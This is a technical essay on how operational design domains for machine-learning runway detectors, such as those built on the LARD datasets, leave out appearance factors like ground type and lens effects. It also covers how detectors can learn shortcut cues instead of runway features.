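# Undeclared airport appearance factors and shortcut features in runway detectors

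## What does an operational design domain say about an airport?

A runway detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image from a camera on an approaching aircraft and returns a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the runway. Engineers are developing these detectors as the first step of vision-based landing, in which software computes the aircraft's position from camera images. Before a detector can go into service, its developers have to state the conditions under which it should work. In aviation, this statement is called the operational design domain (ODD), and in practice it is mostly a list of parameters with permitted ranges, such as distance from the runway, angle of approach and weather. An approach image contains much more than these parameters describe. It can include grass or snow beside the runway, a hangar's shadow across it, rubber from landings, or a reflection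 inside the lens. A detector learns from images, so it may come to depend on any of these features even if the ODD doesn't list them.

Airliners can already land automatically, but the existing systems are expensive to install and maintain and reduce the number of landings per hour, so they are used only in bad weather (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, *LARD*, 2025). Camera-based landing might avoid those drawbacks and help a lone pilot who has too much to do in the last minutes of a flight. Training a detector takes thousands of labelled images, and in 2022 there was no public set of runway images from a pilot's viewpoint. Ducoffe and colleagues, who work at Airbus and French research institutes, built one called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). It comes with a written operational design domain (ODD), so readers can compare what the ODD covers with what the images contain.

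*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a landing system with three stages, a layout taken from the company Daedalean. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. The system then crops the image to that box, and the second stage locates the runway's four corners in the crop. The last stage calculates the aircraft's position and tilt from the corners, using geometry and no machine learning. If the detector draws the box around the wrong object, the system can't easily recover, because the corner stage receives only the crop.

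### From flight conditions to pixels

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, a standard for automated road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted it for aircraft in a concept paper. According to Cappi and colleagues, EASA defines an ODD as the conditions for which developers have designed a particular AI or machine-learning constituent. These conditions can include limits on the time of day, the location and the surrounding environment, among others. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines a constituent as a group of hardware and software items that contains at least one trained model and the processing before and after it.

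Developers choose the ODD's parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes the ODD central to its approach but gives developers no further guidance on defining one. EASA has moved from concept papers towards rules. It published detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for public comment on 10 November 2025, according to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech civil aviation authority.

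Cappi and colleagues begin at the system level, with the geometry of a landing. Their reference is the aiming point, a marked spot on the runway 300 metres beyond the threshold, the line where the runway begins. Three parameters give the aircraft's position relative to that point, and three more give its attitude. The ranges of these six parameters form what the LARD team calls the generic landing approach cone.

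| Declared parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point, measured along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | Slope of the line from the aircraft down to the aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Sideways deviation from the centreline, as an angle at the aiming point | −4° to 4° |
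| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway's heading | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | Nose up or down relative to the horizontal | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Wings tilted left or right | −10° to 10° |

They then add restrictions. The runway must have a "piano", the row of painted stripes just past the threshold. The aircraft may be inside the approach cone of only one runway, because a detector on its own cannot tell which of two parallel runways the crew intends to land on. The whole runway must be visible in the image. (Taken literally, this last demand conflicts with the near end of the distance range. An aircraft 150 metres short of the aiming point has already crossed the threshold, and two of the four corners are behind the camera.)

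Another restriction, to clear daylight with no clouds or precipitation, came instead from the image source, meaning the camera, simulator or virtual globe that produced an image. Cappi and colleagues had chosen to produce their synthetic images with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery and could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They judged this gap acceptable and added it to the system's ODD as a limit on when an aircraft may use the system. The ODD has no entry for the image source's other effects on an image, for instance on its textures or colours.

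All of this describes aircraft and weather, and a detector receives pixels. The first image-level ODD that Cappi and colleagues write down is simply every image a camera could record while landing on a very large set of runways, and they call it unexploitable, since nobody can check a dataset against it. To get something checkable they project the geometry into the image. A runway corner at position (X, Y, Z) in the world lands on pixel (u, v) according to the standard camera equation

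$$ s\,(u, v, 1)^{T} = K\,[R \mid t]\,(X, Y, Z, 1)^{T} $$

where R and t rotate and shift the world into the camera's own coordinates, K holds the focal length and the optical centre, and s is the depth of the corner along the viewing axis. R and t follow from the six cone parameters. Given a runway's coordinates and the camera's settings, then, the declared ranges determine where in the image the runway can appear, how large, and in what shape. They determine nothing about colour or brightness, and nothing at all about the pixels outside the four corners.

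For the rest, Cappi and colleagues propose translating system-level conditions one by one. Weather, for example, might become ranges of contrast and brightness. They also ask experts to name the visual elements that people rely on to recognise a runway. Each parameter needs a recognised name and a defined type, either a continuous range or a set of values. This is sensible for anything an engineer must verify, but it means that a factor enters the ODD only after somebody has thought of it and found a way to express it.

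### What the LARD datasets contain

The first version of LARD has 14,433 training images, all synthetic. They show 32 runways at 16 airports, about 451 images per runway, counting a strip that aircraft can use from both ends as two runways. The test set has 2,315 images. Most are synthetic views of 79 runways at 40 airports that do not appear in training. The other 103 are frames from videos of real landings, which Ducoffe and colleagues labelled by hand. Their paper gives 2,221 synthetic test images, which does not fit the total. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,212, which does fit.

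The 14,000 training images sample the approach cone densely, but they show only 16 airports, so each airport's grass, paving and buildings recur in about 900 images. When Dario and colleagues set aside part of the training data for validation, they split it by runway because images of one runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked information between the two parts. Even a split by runway can put the two ends of a single strip, which have the same surroundings, in different parts.

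Ducoffe and colleagues also checked the images against the cone, and only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images they used, or about 64 percent, fell inside it. This is probably because they generated positions by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of each range, which can produce values outside the range. An image has to be in range on all six parameters, so if each parameter independently stayed in range 93 percent of the time, only about 65 percent of images would qualify. About a third of the images therefore fell outside the dataset's own ODD, even though the ODD listed these factors and every synthetic image had exact records of them.

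The second version, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), starts from the 300 airports with the most traffic and keeps 260. Many of these have several runways, whereas the first version had only single-runway airports. The new approach cone runs from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the threshold, which removes the conflict over visible corners. The lateral angle is more restricted, now within 3° of the centreline, but most of the other angles have wider ranges than before, so the paper's description of the cone as tighter is only partly right. The vertical path angle may lie between −1.8° and −5.2°, and pitch between −15° and 5° (conference slides by Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025), also titled *LARD 2.0*, print the pitch range with the opposite sign). Roll may reach 30° either way beyond 4,500 metres, 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10° closer in. Yaw may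 reach 24° beyond 2,500 metres and 18.5° closer in.

The camera equation gives a runway's width in pixels at these distances. In Bougacha and colleagues' published sample scenario, images are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, so the focal length is about 887 pixels. A runway 45 metres wide, a common width at large airports, then spans roughly 140 pixels at 280 metres and 7 pixels at 6,000 metres, the far end of the cone, where nearly everything in the image is something other than runway.

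The images now come from Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The generator takes 30 random poses per runway, ten in each of three distance segments, and renders the same poses in every source. With about 980 runways, that should give about 30,000 images per source. About 110,000 images remain after quality control; the slides give a total of 115,259, with between 18,125 (Bing Maps) and 26,959 (Flight Simulator) per source. The images are still restricted to fine weather. The two simulators can render clouds and night, but the virtual globes cannot, and the authors wanted to compare sources. They used about half of the airports for training and the other half for testing, so that a detector cannot score well by recognising a place.

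Quality control made the dataset lean towards clean runway markings. Bougacha and colleagues dropped airports with poor satellite imagery and discarded images in which runway markings were missing or heavily degraded. It was reasonable to remove faults of the image source, but real runways can have badly worn paint too. The ODD requires stripes but does not specify their condition, so a reader could not detect this bias from the list of parameters alone.

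LARD 2.0 also sorts runways by how well they fit the cone. A runway is "In ODD" when every parameter is in range, and "Extended ODD" when at least one parameter exceeds its limit but stays within twice that limit. This distinction affects how developers score detectors.

The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, exceeds a threshold. If both boxes are 20 pixels square and the predicted one sits 4 pixels too far to one side, the ratio is 320/480, or 0.67, which passes at the common threshold of 0.5 but fails at the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for a safety-critical use. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real runways that the detector found. Lowering the confidence at which the detector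 reports a box tends to raise recall and lower precision, and average precision summarises that trade-off in one number between 0 and 1. The "mean" is an average over object classes, and there is only one here. A plain "mAP" usually also averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on In ODD runways. It reached an mAP of 0.697 on In ODD test runways, with 0.967 at the 0.5 threshold and 0.812 at 0.75, so it found nearly all the runways but placed many boxes somewhat loosely. Another detector, which also had Extended ODD runways as training targets, scored 0.627 on the same test. Much of that gap arises because the second detector also draws boxes around runways just outside the cone, and the strict score counts those as false detections even where the runway is clearly visible. When the researchers counted such boxes as correct wherever that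 improved the score, the two detectors scored almost the same, at 0.688 and 0.698.

Because mAP pools a whole test set, it can hide a failure that affects a few images of one kind. If 2 percent of the runways lay in pale sand and a detector missed all of them, recall would drop by only two points. The score also describes only the images used to compute it. For example, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) reports mAP on 2,886 synthetic validation images from LARD.

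### Complete with respect to what?

Cappi and colleagues list several requirements for a dataset, using definitions from a draft standard by the aviation bodies EUROCAE and SAE. Completeness is the extent to which a dataset covers the ODD, according to specified criteria. Representativeness is stricter, requiring the data to span the full range of every ODD parameter and to match the distribution specified for each parameter in operation. A dataset with images from every distance, but nine-tenths of them from the last kilometre, would cover the full range of distances but would not be representative if the aircraft spends most of the landing further out.

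Both requirements take the list of parameters as given. The first can be called dataset completeness. It is different from parameter completeness, which means that the list includes everything that materially changes the detector's performance. A dataset can be complete even when its parameter list is not. For example, a detector might fail where the ground beside the runway is pale sand, while the dataset covers every combination of distance, angle and attitude with images of green airfields. This dataset is complete for the listed parameters. More images of green airfields would not help, because the list has no parameter for the ground.

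Kaakai and colleagues have a category for the images on which such a detector fails. A "novelty" is a data point that lies inside the ODD as described but would have counted as an outlier if the description had included at least one more parameter. They attribute novelties to insufficient characterisation of the ODD. The category is useful but works best in hindsight, because a point becomes recognisable as a novelty once somebody knows which parameter was missing.

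Their paper also groups the parameters that an ODD normally contains. Environmental parameters describe what lies outside the aircraft, including brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude and pitch, and system health parameters cover wear and faults. LARD's ODD covers these groups unevenly. All six of its numerical ranges concern the aircraft's position and attitude. It covers the environment only with a phrase about daylight and weather and a few conditions on the runway, and it omits the health of the camera.

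The representativeness check on the first LARD dataset also uses only geometric features. Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set reflects the image-level ODD faithfully, and they compare the training set with it on the runway's position in the image, the proportions and area of its box, the share of the box that the runway fills, and distance. Under completeness, they present a world map of the airports and point to the resulting variety of grass, snow, dirt, city, water and mountains. But the ODD declares no parameter for surroundings, so there is no defined range for the data to cover, and the map cannot show whether sixteen training airports are enough or which kind of ground is missing.

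### One approach image, sorted

Suppose an aircraft is two kilometres from a runway late on a dry September afternoon, descending normally and lined up with the centreline. The table uses the first LARD ODD to sort what the aircraft's camera records.

| In the image | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size, place and outline of the runway | Declared | Follows from the six cone parameters, the camera and the runway's dimensions |
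| Stripes at the threshold | Declared | They must be present; how worn they may be is open |
| All four corners in view | Declared | The runway must be fully visible |
| Daylight | Declared | No range for the height or direction of the sun |
| Thin haze over the far end | Partly declared | Fog is excluded, but no visibility figure marks where clear air ends |
| Brown grass on one side, gravel on the other | Undeclared | No parameter for the surrounding ground |
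| Shadow of a hangar across the runway | Undeclared | Daylight permits it and nothing describes it |
| Dark tyre marks where aircraft touch down | Undeclared | No parameter for the state of the surface |
| A rectangle of fresh asphalt | Undeclared | No parameter for the state of the surface |
| Lens flare from the low sun | Undeclared | No parameter for effects inside the camera |
| Blocky edges from image compression | Undeclared | No parameter for image processing |

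An undeclared factor may be harmless. Cappi and colleagues say that the colour of the surrounding ground should have no effect on detection, and that a detector must still work on a runway without tyre marks. These are requirements on the detector, but the ODD gives no range of ground colours or tyre marks over which to test them.

Haze poses another problem because an ODD can include a condition that is missing from the data used to verify it. Dario and colleagues point out that LARD's records hold each image's airport, runway, aircraft position, attitude and estimated time of day, but no weather or lighting. When they added artificial fog to test images, the records stayed the same, and a check against the approach cone would have passed every foggy image whose position was in range.

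The undeclared factors in the table also differ in whether they depend on the airport, the camera or the time of day. Gravel, tyre marks and the asphalt patch are part of the airport and will appear in most images of it for months. Testing on unseen airports, as LARD 2.0 does, varies these factors, though haphazardly. Flare and compression depend on the camera and its software, so changing the airport does not vary them. LARD's first generator saves its images as JPEG files, a compressed format, and Ducoffe and colleagues caution that Google does not disclose how it merges and adapts its satellite pictures, which may introduce biases of its own. The hangar's shadow moves during the day at a real airport, but in a virtual globe that drapes satellite photographs over the terrain, it stays where it was when the photograph was taken.

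## Can a finite list of parameters be complete?

No practical parameter list describes everything in an approach image, down to each patch of grass. Cappi and colleagues observe that a list covering the weather, terrain and infrastructure of a landing "could be infinite depending on the level of details". Researchers on road vehicles take the same view. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, call any such list "unlikely to be complete", and according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation.

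Assurance requires only parameter completeness, so the list can omit anything that makes no material difference to the detector. A finite list can be complete in this sense. But whether a particular list is complete depends on the trained detector, and engineers normally write the list before they have a trained detector.

### A condition for "enough"

Let z be the values of the declared parameters for one image, such as LARD's distance and angles, and let u be the value of an undeclared factor, such as the type of ground beside the runway. A failure is an image in which the detector misses the runway or draws a wrong box. The list is sufficient for that detector if

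$$P(\text{failure} \mid z, u) = P(\text{failure} \mid z)$$

for every z in the ODD and every u that can occur. Someone who already knows the distance and angles then learns nothing about the chance of a failure from hearing that the ground is sand. A sufficient list does not imply a good detector. One that misses 30 percent of runways at five kilometres, over grass and sand alike, meets the condition at that distance.

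The right-hand side is an average over the kinds of ground that occur together with z:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid z) = \sum_u P(u \mid z)\, P(\text{failure} \mid z, u)$$

If the condition holds, the mix of ground types in the test set doesn't matter, and a test on green airfields gives the right failure rate for desert ones. Otherwise, the measured rate applies only to that mix.

Exact equality is too much to expect of a neural network, because almost any visible change shifts its outputs a little. A weaker version allows a stated margin ε:

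$$\left| P(\text{failure} \mid z, u) - P(\text{failure} \mid z) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

The margin has to be small compared with the failure rate the landing system can tolerate. If that rate is 1 in 1,000 and the margin is one percentage point, sand could raise the failure rate from 1 to 11 in 1,000 and still count as harmless.

"Every u" also needs a limit. If u recorded the value of every pixel, P(failure | z, u) would be either 0 or 1, because a trained detector normally gives the same output for the same image. Exact equality could then hold only where the detector always failed or never failed. The condition is useful for coarser factors, such as ground type or the height of the sun, which leave the rest of the image free to vary. Engineers can therefore show only that a list is sufficient with respect to the factors they have considered. They also have to consider combinations,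 because low sun and a wet runway may each be harmless alone but together produce glare that hides the threshold stripes.

LARD's six pose parameters are not sufficient for at least one runway detector. When Dario and colleagues corrupted their test images without changing the recorded poses, the share of images with an error rose from 20 percent to between 24 and 82 percent, depending on the corruption. The ODD excludes the fog they added, but it has no entry for sensor noise or a defocused lens.

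### Different detectors, different lists

Two detectors trained for the same ODD could rely on different cues. One might look for a dark strip against lighter or greener ground, and the other for the white paint at the threshold. Pale concrete in pale sand may defeat the first without affecting the second, while worn paint may do the opposite. The parameter list would therefore have to include ground type for the first detector and paint condition for the second. An engineer could include both, but a network may have learned any number of other cues, and the ODD doesn't show which ones.

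Dario and colleagues use the term "model scope" for the set of all inputs on which a particular model is correct. Different models have different scopes, even with the same ODD. They describe the scope as purely theoretical, since determining its boundary would require knowing the true answer and the model's answer for every possible image. Testing can find images outside the scope, but it can't determine the full boundary.

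In LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues trained five runway detectors with the same architecture and settings, each on images from a single source. The detector trained on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from every other source. The one trained on Google Earth Studio generalized better to most other sources, perhaps because that tool combines satellite pictures with 3D rendering. Including image source in the parameter list is therefore much more important for the X-Plane detector than for the Google Earth Studio one. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, so broader training can weaken the effect of a factor and may shorten the list that a detector needs.

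Those detectors had different training data, but detectors trained on the same data can also behave differently. A task is underspecified when the data and the test score don't single out one model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a way to train several models that score about equally in familiar conditions but behave differently elsewhere. It concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) recommends "stress tests", which use inputs designed to check a stated expectation about the model, because they can check more than a test set that resembles the training data. Both papers are about machine learning in general, and neither reports how often runway detectors differ in this way.

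The problem may be milder in practice. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that image classifiers' accuracy on familiar data often closely predicts their accuracy on shifted data, though there are obvious counterexamples. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world changes in data, the average standard deviation was 2.6 percent on shifted data and 2.0 percent on familiar data. The two figures may be so close because each WILDS dataset has several training domains and a shifted validation set for choosing among models. LARD 2.0 has some of the same variety, with many airports and five image sources.

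However, these are averages over whole test sets. Two detectors can each miss 5 percent of runways but miss different ones, and the parameters that belong on each detector's list depend on which runways it misses. The WILDS comparison also leaves out two datasets whose shifted score varied more because it came from a small subgroup, and a rare kind of airport is also a small subgroup.

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid distinguish the domain that people write down from the one in which the model actually works. They argue that adding detail to the written domain does not remove the mismatch and may create false confidence. They give the example of a piece of street art that YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. (Dario and colleagues used a small version of the same detector for runways.) Ryan and McDermid would prefer to work out the domain by examining the trained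 model, but they are unsure how feasible this is, and their paper reports no experiment. Retraining can also change the model's domain, so a list that was sufficient for one version may not be sufficient for the next.

### What a longer list costs

Engineers could respond by listing every factor they can think of. To test against such a list, they divide each parameter into a few values or ranges. Each combination of these is a cell, and the number of cells is the product of the number of values or ranges for each parameter. Ten parameters with two values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and thirty give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours per image source to render a nominal 30,000 images. At that rate, rendering one image for each of the 2³⁰ cells would take about 60 to 160 years on the same hardware.

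Two values per parameter is also very coarse. Dividing each of LARD's six pose parameters into five ranges gives 15,625 cells, more than the 12,212 synthetic training images that Dario and colleagues took from the first dataset. Even then, none of the cells distinguishes grass from sand. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) warn that as the number of factors of influence grows, validly demonstrating performance could require millions of test samples in the worst case.

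*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must turn continuous factors into a finite set of values. Wide ranges leave fewer cells to test, but they hide variation within each range. The nearest distance segment in LARD 2.0 runs from 280 to 2,500 metres, and over that segment a 45-metre-wide runway shrinks from about 140 pixels wide to 16. If testers record only the segment, the exact distance within it becomes an undeclared factor again.

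Software testers can avoid the full grid through combinatorial interaction testing, which uses a small set of tests in which every combination of values of any two parameters, or any three, appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 9 of 34 valid tests cover every valid pair. It also cites earlier findings that software failures typically involve one or two parameters and generally fewer than six. The proportion of tests that can be skipped grows with the number of parameters. Thirty two-valued parameters have 1,740 pairs of values, and eight well-chosen tests can cover them all. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) offers the technique as an option for image classifiers when there are too many subgroups, although some subgroups then go untested.

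The finding about one or two parameters comes from conventional software, and it may not hold for a network that combines thousands of pixels. Eight images are also too few to establish a failure rate. The test plan can include pairs involving ground type only if ground type is on the list.

In Cappi and colleagues' process, engineers can also shorten the list when it has too many image-level parameters to handle, by looking for dependencies among them. This removes real redundancy, but a dependency may hold only at the airports in the data. For example, if snow always occurs with low sun at those airports, the two look like one parameter, but the dependency fails at a snowy airport at noon.

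### Where an unnamed factor fits in the data-centred method

Kaakai and colleagues set out a procedure for aviation ODDs that came from the industry's standards work. It starts with the operational domain, which specifies all foreseeable conditions in which the complete product must work. Engineers allocate parts of this domain to each layer of the design, from the system down to the machine-learning constituent and the model inside it, so each layer has its own ODD. They describe each ODD by its parameters, their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often the values occur. They then sort the data the model could encounter into categories and work out each category's possible effects on the model, the resulting requirements and the safeguards to build. They can later add parameters or change ranges based on testing and experience in service.

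Their example is a model used during take-off, with two parameters, altitude and airspeed. Airspeed is given as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. The constituent's ODD runs from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and up to Mach 0.4. The model's ODD begins at 0 feet because there is too little take-off data from below sea level.

| Category | Definition | Take-off example | Does the definition involve a missing parameter? |
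|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD and correct under the requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | No |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at an extreme value | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | No |
| Corner case | Parameters at their extremes together; may be feasible or infeasible | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft (feasible); Mach 0 at 15,000 ft (infeasible, as no runway is that high) | No |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Sometimes: one more parameter might have made the point nominal |
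| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft | No |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as described, but outside it if the description had one more parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warmer air | Yes |

Any of these categories can contain an image with sand in it. Only novelty, and the outliers that someone excluded by mistake, have definitions that allow for a parameter nobody named. In the take-off example the missing parameter is air temperature, which changes the speed of sound and so the Mach number. (The figures are only illustrative: at a fixed true airspeed, a drop from Mach 0.3 to 0.225 would take air at about 190 °C.)

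Novelty fits some runway cases badly because, by definition, the missing parameter would have excluded the image. An airline may well want to land at desert airports. If engineers add ground type to the list and permit sand, an image of a desert runway belongs inside the ODD, and they have to improve the detector rather than keep the aircraft away.

Kaakai and colleagues also concede that monitoring may not detect novelties during operation, since engineers who could detect the relevant feature would already have made it a parameter. A check on the model's output can catch some of the resulting errors, such as a box far too wide for the aircraft's distance. It would probably miss a box around a parallel taxiway, because the box would have a plausible shape. As the main protection, they recommend identifying the parameters rigorously, but novelties arise where that identification has already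 fallen short.

Recorded data might seem a better guide than experts. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider ODD descriptions often incomplete and propose to derive the ODD from data collected earlier. Each recorded condition becomes a point xᵢ in the parameter space, with a bell-shaped function αᵢ that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance from the point. They combine these functions into

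$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

and count a new condition x as inside the ODD when α(x) reaches a threshold. This can capture dependencies between parameters that a table of separate ranges misses. The parameters themselves are still whatever somebody chose to record. If the records hold only poses, a green airfield and a desert one seen from the same position are the same point, and the method merges such duplicates before it starts.

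### What experts can reasonably promise

Engineers can defend a finite list without claiming that it contains everything. Kaakai and colleagues require only foreseeable conditions, and Mattioli and colleagues only relevant ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that covering all essential scenarios is also ambitious in conventional testing, where engineers have developed systematic methods for it. A finite list is also easier to defend for runways, because standards govern their markings and their positions don't change. Koopman and Fratrik offer their own list as a starting point for a public master list, which would let developers benefit from each other's findings.

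The list can also improve. Cappi and colleagues describe their workflow as highly iterative. Engineers may revise the system-level ODD when they can't translate it into image properties, and tests of the model may reveal that the dataset has too few images of certain airports.

Mattioli and colleagues make the stronger claim that specifying a dataset produces an "exhaustive list of attributes". They derive the attributes from the ODD, so the list can cover everything in the ODD as written, but it will miss any factor that the ODD omits.

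"Foreseeable" is a reasonable standard, but it is harder to judge in advance which parameters are relevant. Cappi et al. and Mattioli et al. both describe narrowing the conditions to situations that a human could handle, but a network can be sensitive to slight sensor noise that a pilot may not notice. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that fog or rain, which are difficult for people, are equally difficult for a model. Dario et al.'s results fit that warning, since their heaviest fog caused fewer errors than their mildest noise, although the two severity scales aren't directly comparable.

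Engineers can revise the list to include a missing factor only after a failure has occurred, in a test or in service, and someone has traced its cause. After adding the factor and perhaps retraining the detector, they have to recheck the older entries. Repeating this process does not by itself show that the list is complete.

### Airport identity as a catch-all parameter

Engineers could avoid naming the grass, paving and hangars one by one by putting the airport itself on the list. LARD's records already identify the airport and runway in each synthetic image. Let a be the airport, and suppose that a factor u never changes at a given airport. Knowing a then settles u, so

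$$P(\text{failure} \mid z, a, u) = P(\text{failure} \mid z, a)$$

holds automatically. It holds for every detector, and nobody has to know which features of the airport matter.

Many features change, though, as grass turns brown, snow falls and tyre marks build up. Bougacha and colleagues found that the runway corners in their source database were usually a few metres out, and could be further out after crews had renewed or repainted the markings. The same airport looks different in each of their five image sources. Cappi and colleagues add that the distribution of weather can depend on the airport, giving Toulouse and Montreal as an example, so a poor result at one airport could come from its weather or from its surroundings. Adding the date, hour and camera to the list would separate these causes better, but each combination would then occur about once, which is almost the same as using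 the whole image as the parameter.

Including airport identity as a parameter also multiplies the number of cells to cover. Combining 260 airports with 15,625 pose cells gives about 4 million cells, and the roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 could cover at most 3 percent of them.

The label of an untested airport provides no information about performance there. Distance is a quantity, so tests at 2,000 and 2,200 metres support some conclusion about 2,100 metres. Airport names have no such order, and P(failure | z, a) has not been measured for a new airport.

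Developers could limit the ODD to a closed list of tested airports, which is clear but abandons the goal of a detector for runways in general. Alternatively, they could treat the tested airports as a sample, whose size is the number of airports, however many images each contributes. Bougacha and colleagues reserve about half of their airports, or roughly 130, for testing. If those 130 were a random draw from all airports and a detector met its target at every one, developers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it would miss the target at no more than about 2.3 percent of airports, because 0.977 to the power of 130 is about 0.05.

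Bougacha and colleagues chose the busiest airports for LARD 2.0 and dropped those with poor imagery, so the sample is not random. Even with a random sample, the 2.3 percent would describe airports as a group and would not show whether a particular new airport is among the bad ones. To judge that, developers would have to compare the new airport with the tested ones by ground, paving, markings and surroundings, which requires the list of features that the airport's name was meant to replace.

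## When is a cue a shortcut?

Some useful cues for detecting a runway lie outside it. For example, people looking for a distant runway may pick out the airport first. A detector's reliance on the surroundings is therefore not always a fault, and engineers need a way to decide when it is.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as real-world use. In the paper's toy example, a small neural network learned to tell stars from moons. The training images always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but it did no better than chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by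 shape or by the number of white pixels would also have fit the training data, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and nothing in the data showed that shape was the intended rule.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules don't fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new images of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on new images of the same kind but fails on systematically different ones, while the intended rule works on both. A good score on images held back for testing is therefore evidence against overfitting but not against a shortcut.

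Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, instead define shortcuts in terms of the task. A correlation between the answer and an input feature is spurious, however strong, if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Many airports in wet climates have grass beside the runway, and more photographs of those airports won't change that. Other correlations come from how people collected the data. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann et al., 2023) describes the many tools built to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative cases came from different sources, and most of the models learned systematic differences between the sources, such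 as the patient's pose. The same could happen to a runway detector if its runway images came from a flight simulator and its highway images came from a road camera.

The two definitions can disagree. In LARD, most runways lie near the centre of the image, because of the approach cone and the direction of the camera. If a detector learned to expect them there, it would be taking a shortcut according to Steinmann and colleagues, since position isn't part of what makes something a runway. Geirhos and colleagues' definition would apply only if the rule failed somewhere, for instance with a different camera mounting. Cappi and colleagues did find that runways in real cockpit footage sit slightly towards the bottom right. (Many detectors use convolutions, which make location harder to exploit, so this cue may matter less than others.)

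Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how researchers use the word "spurious" and found that very few rely on a causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, doesn't generalise, isn't one a human would use, or does harm. One of these objections can apply without the others. Tides and moonlight, for example, are correlated only because both depend on the phase of the moon, yet either can be predicted from the other fairly well.

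For a runway detector, it makes sense to define a shortcut as a cue that predicts the right answer in the development data, is not part of what makes the object a runway, and can fail elsewhere. Somebody who knows airports has to judge the last two conditions. Müller and colleagues argue that such human judgment is unavoidable, because a model learns only from statistics and may lack the outside knowledge needed to tell valid correlations from spurious ones.

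### Why training rewards any predictive cue

During training, an algorithm adjusts the detector to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. The labels give the position of the runway and no reason for it. A common loss for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a box contains a runway, is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The effect of one example on the model's raw score s, before its conversion to a probability, is

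$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\right| = 1 - p$$

An untrained model with p = 0.5 gets a push of 0.5. If it then learns to use grass and p rises to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, which leaves little to make it learn the markings. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as the loss encouraging networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor. A runway without grass would still produce a strong push, but such runways may be rare in the training data. Steinmann and colleagues also warn that very large models may memorise these exceptions instead of learning the relevant features.

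Whether a cue becomes a shortcut also depends on how easily a network can extract it from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this the cue's availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on generated images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise found that larger patches added to images made stronger shortcuts.

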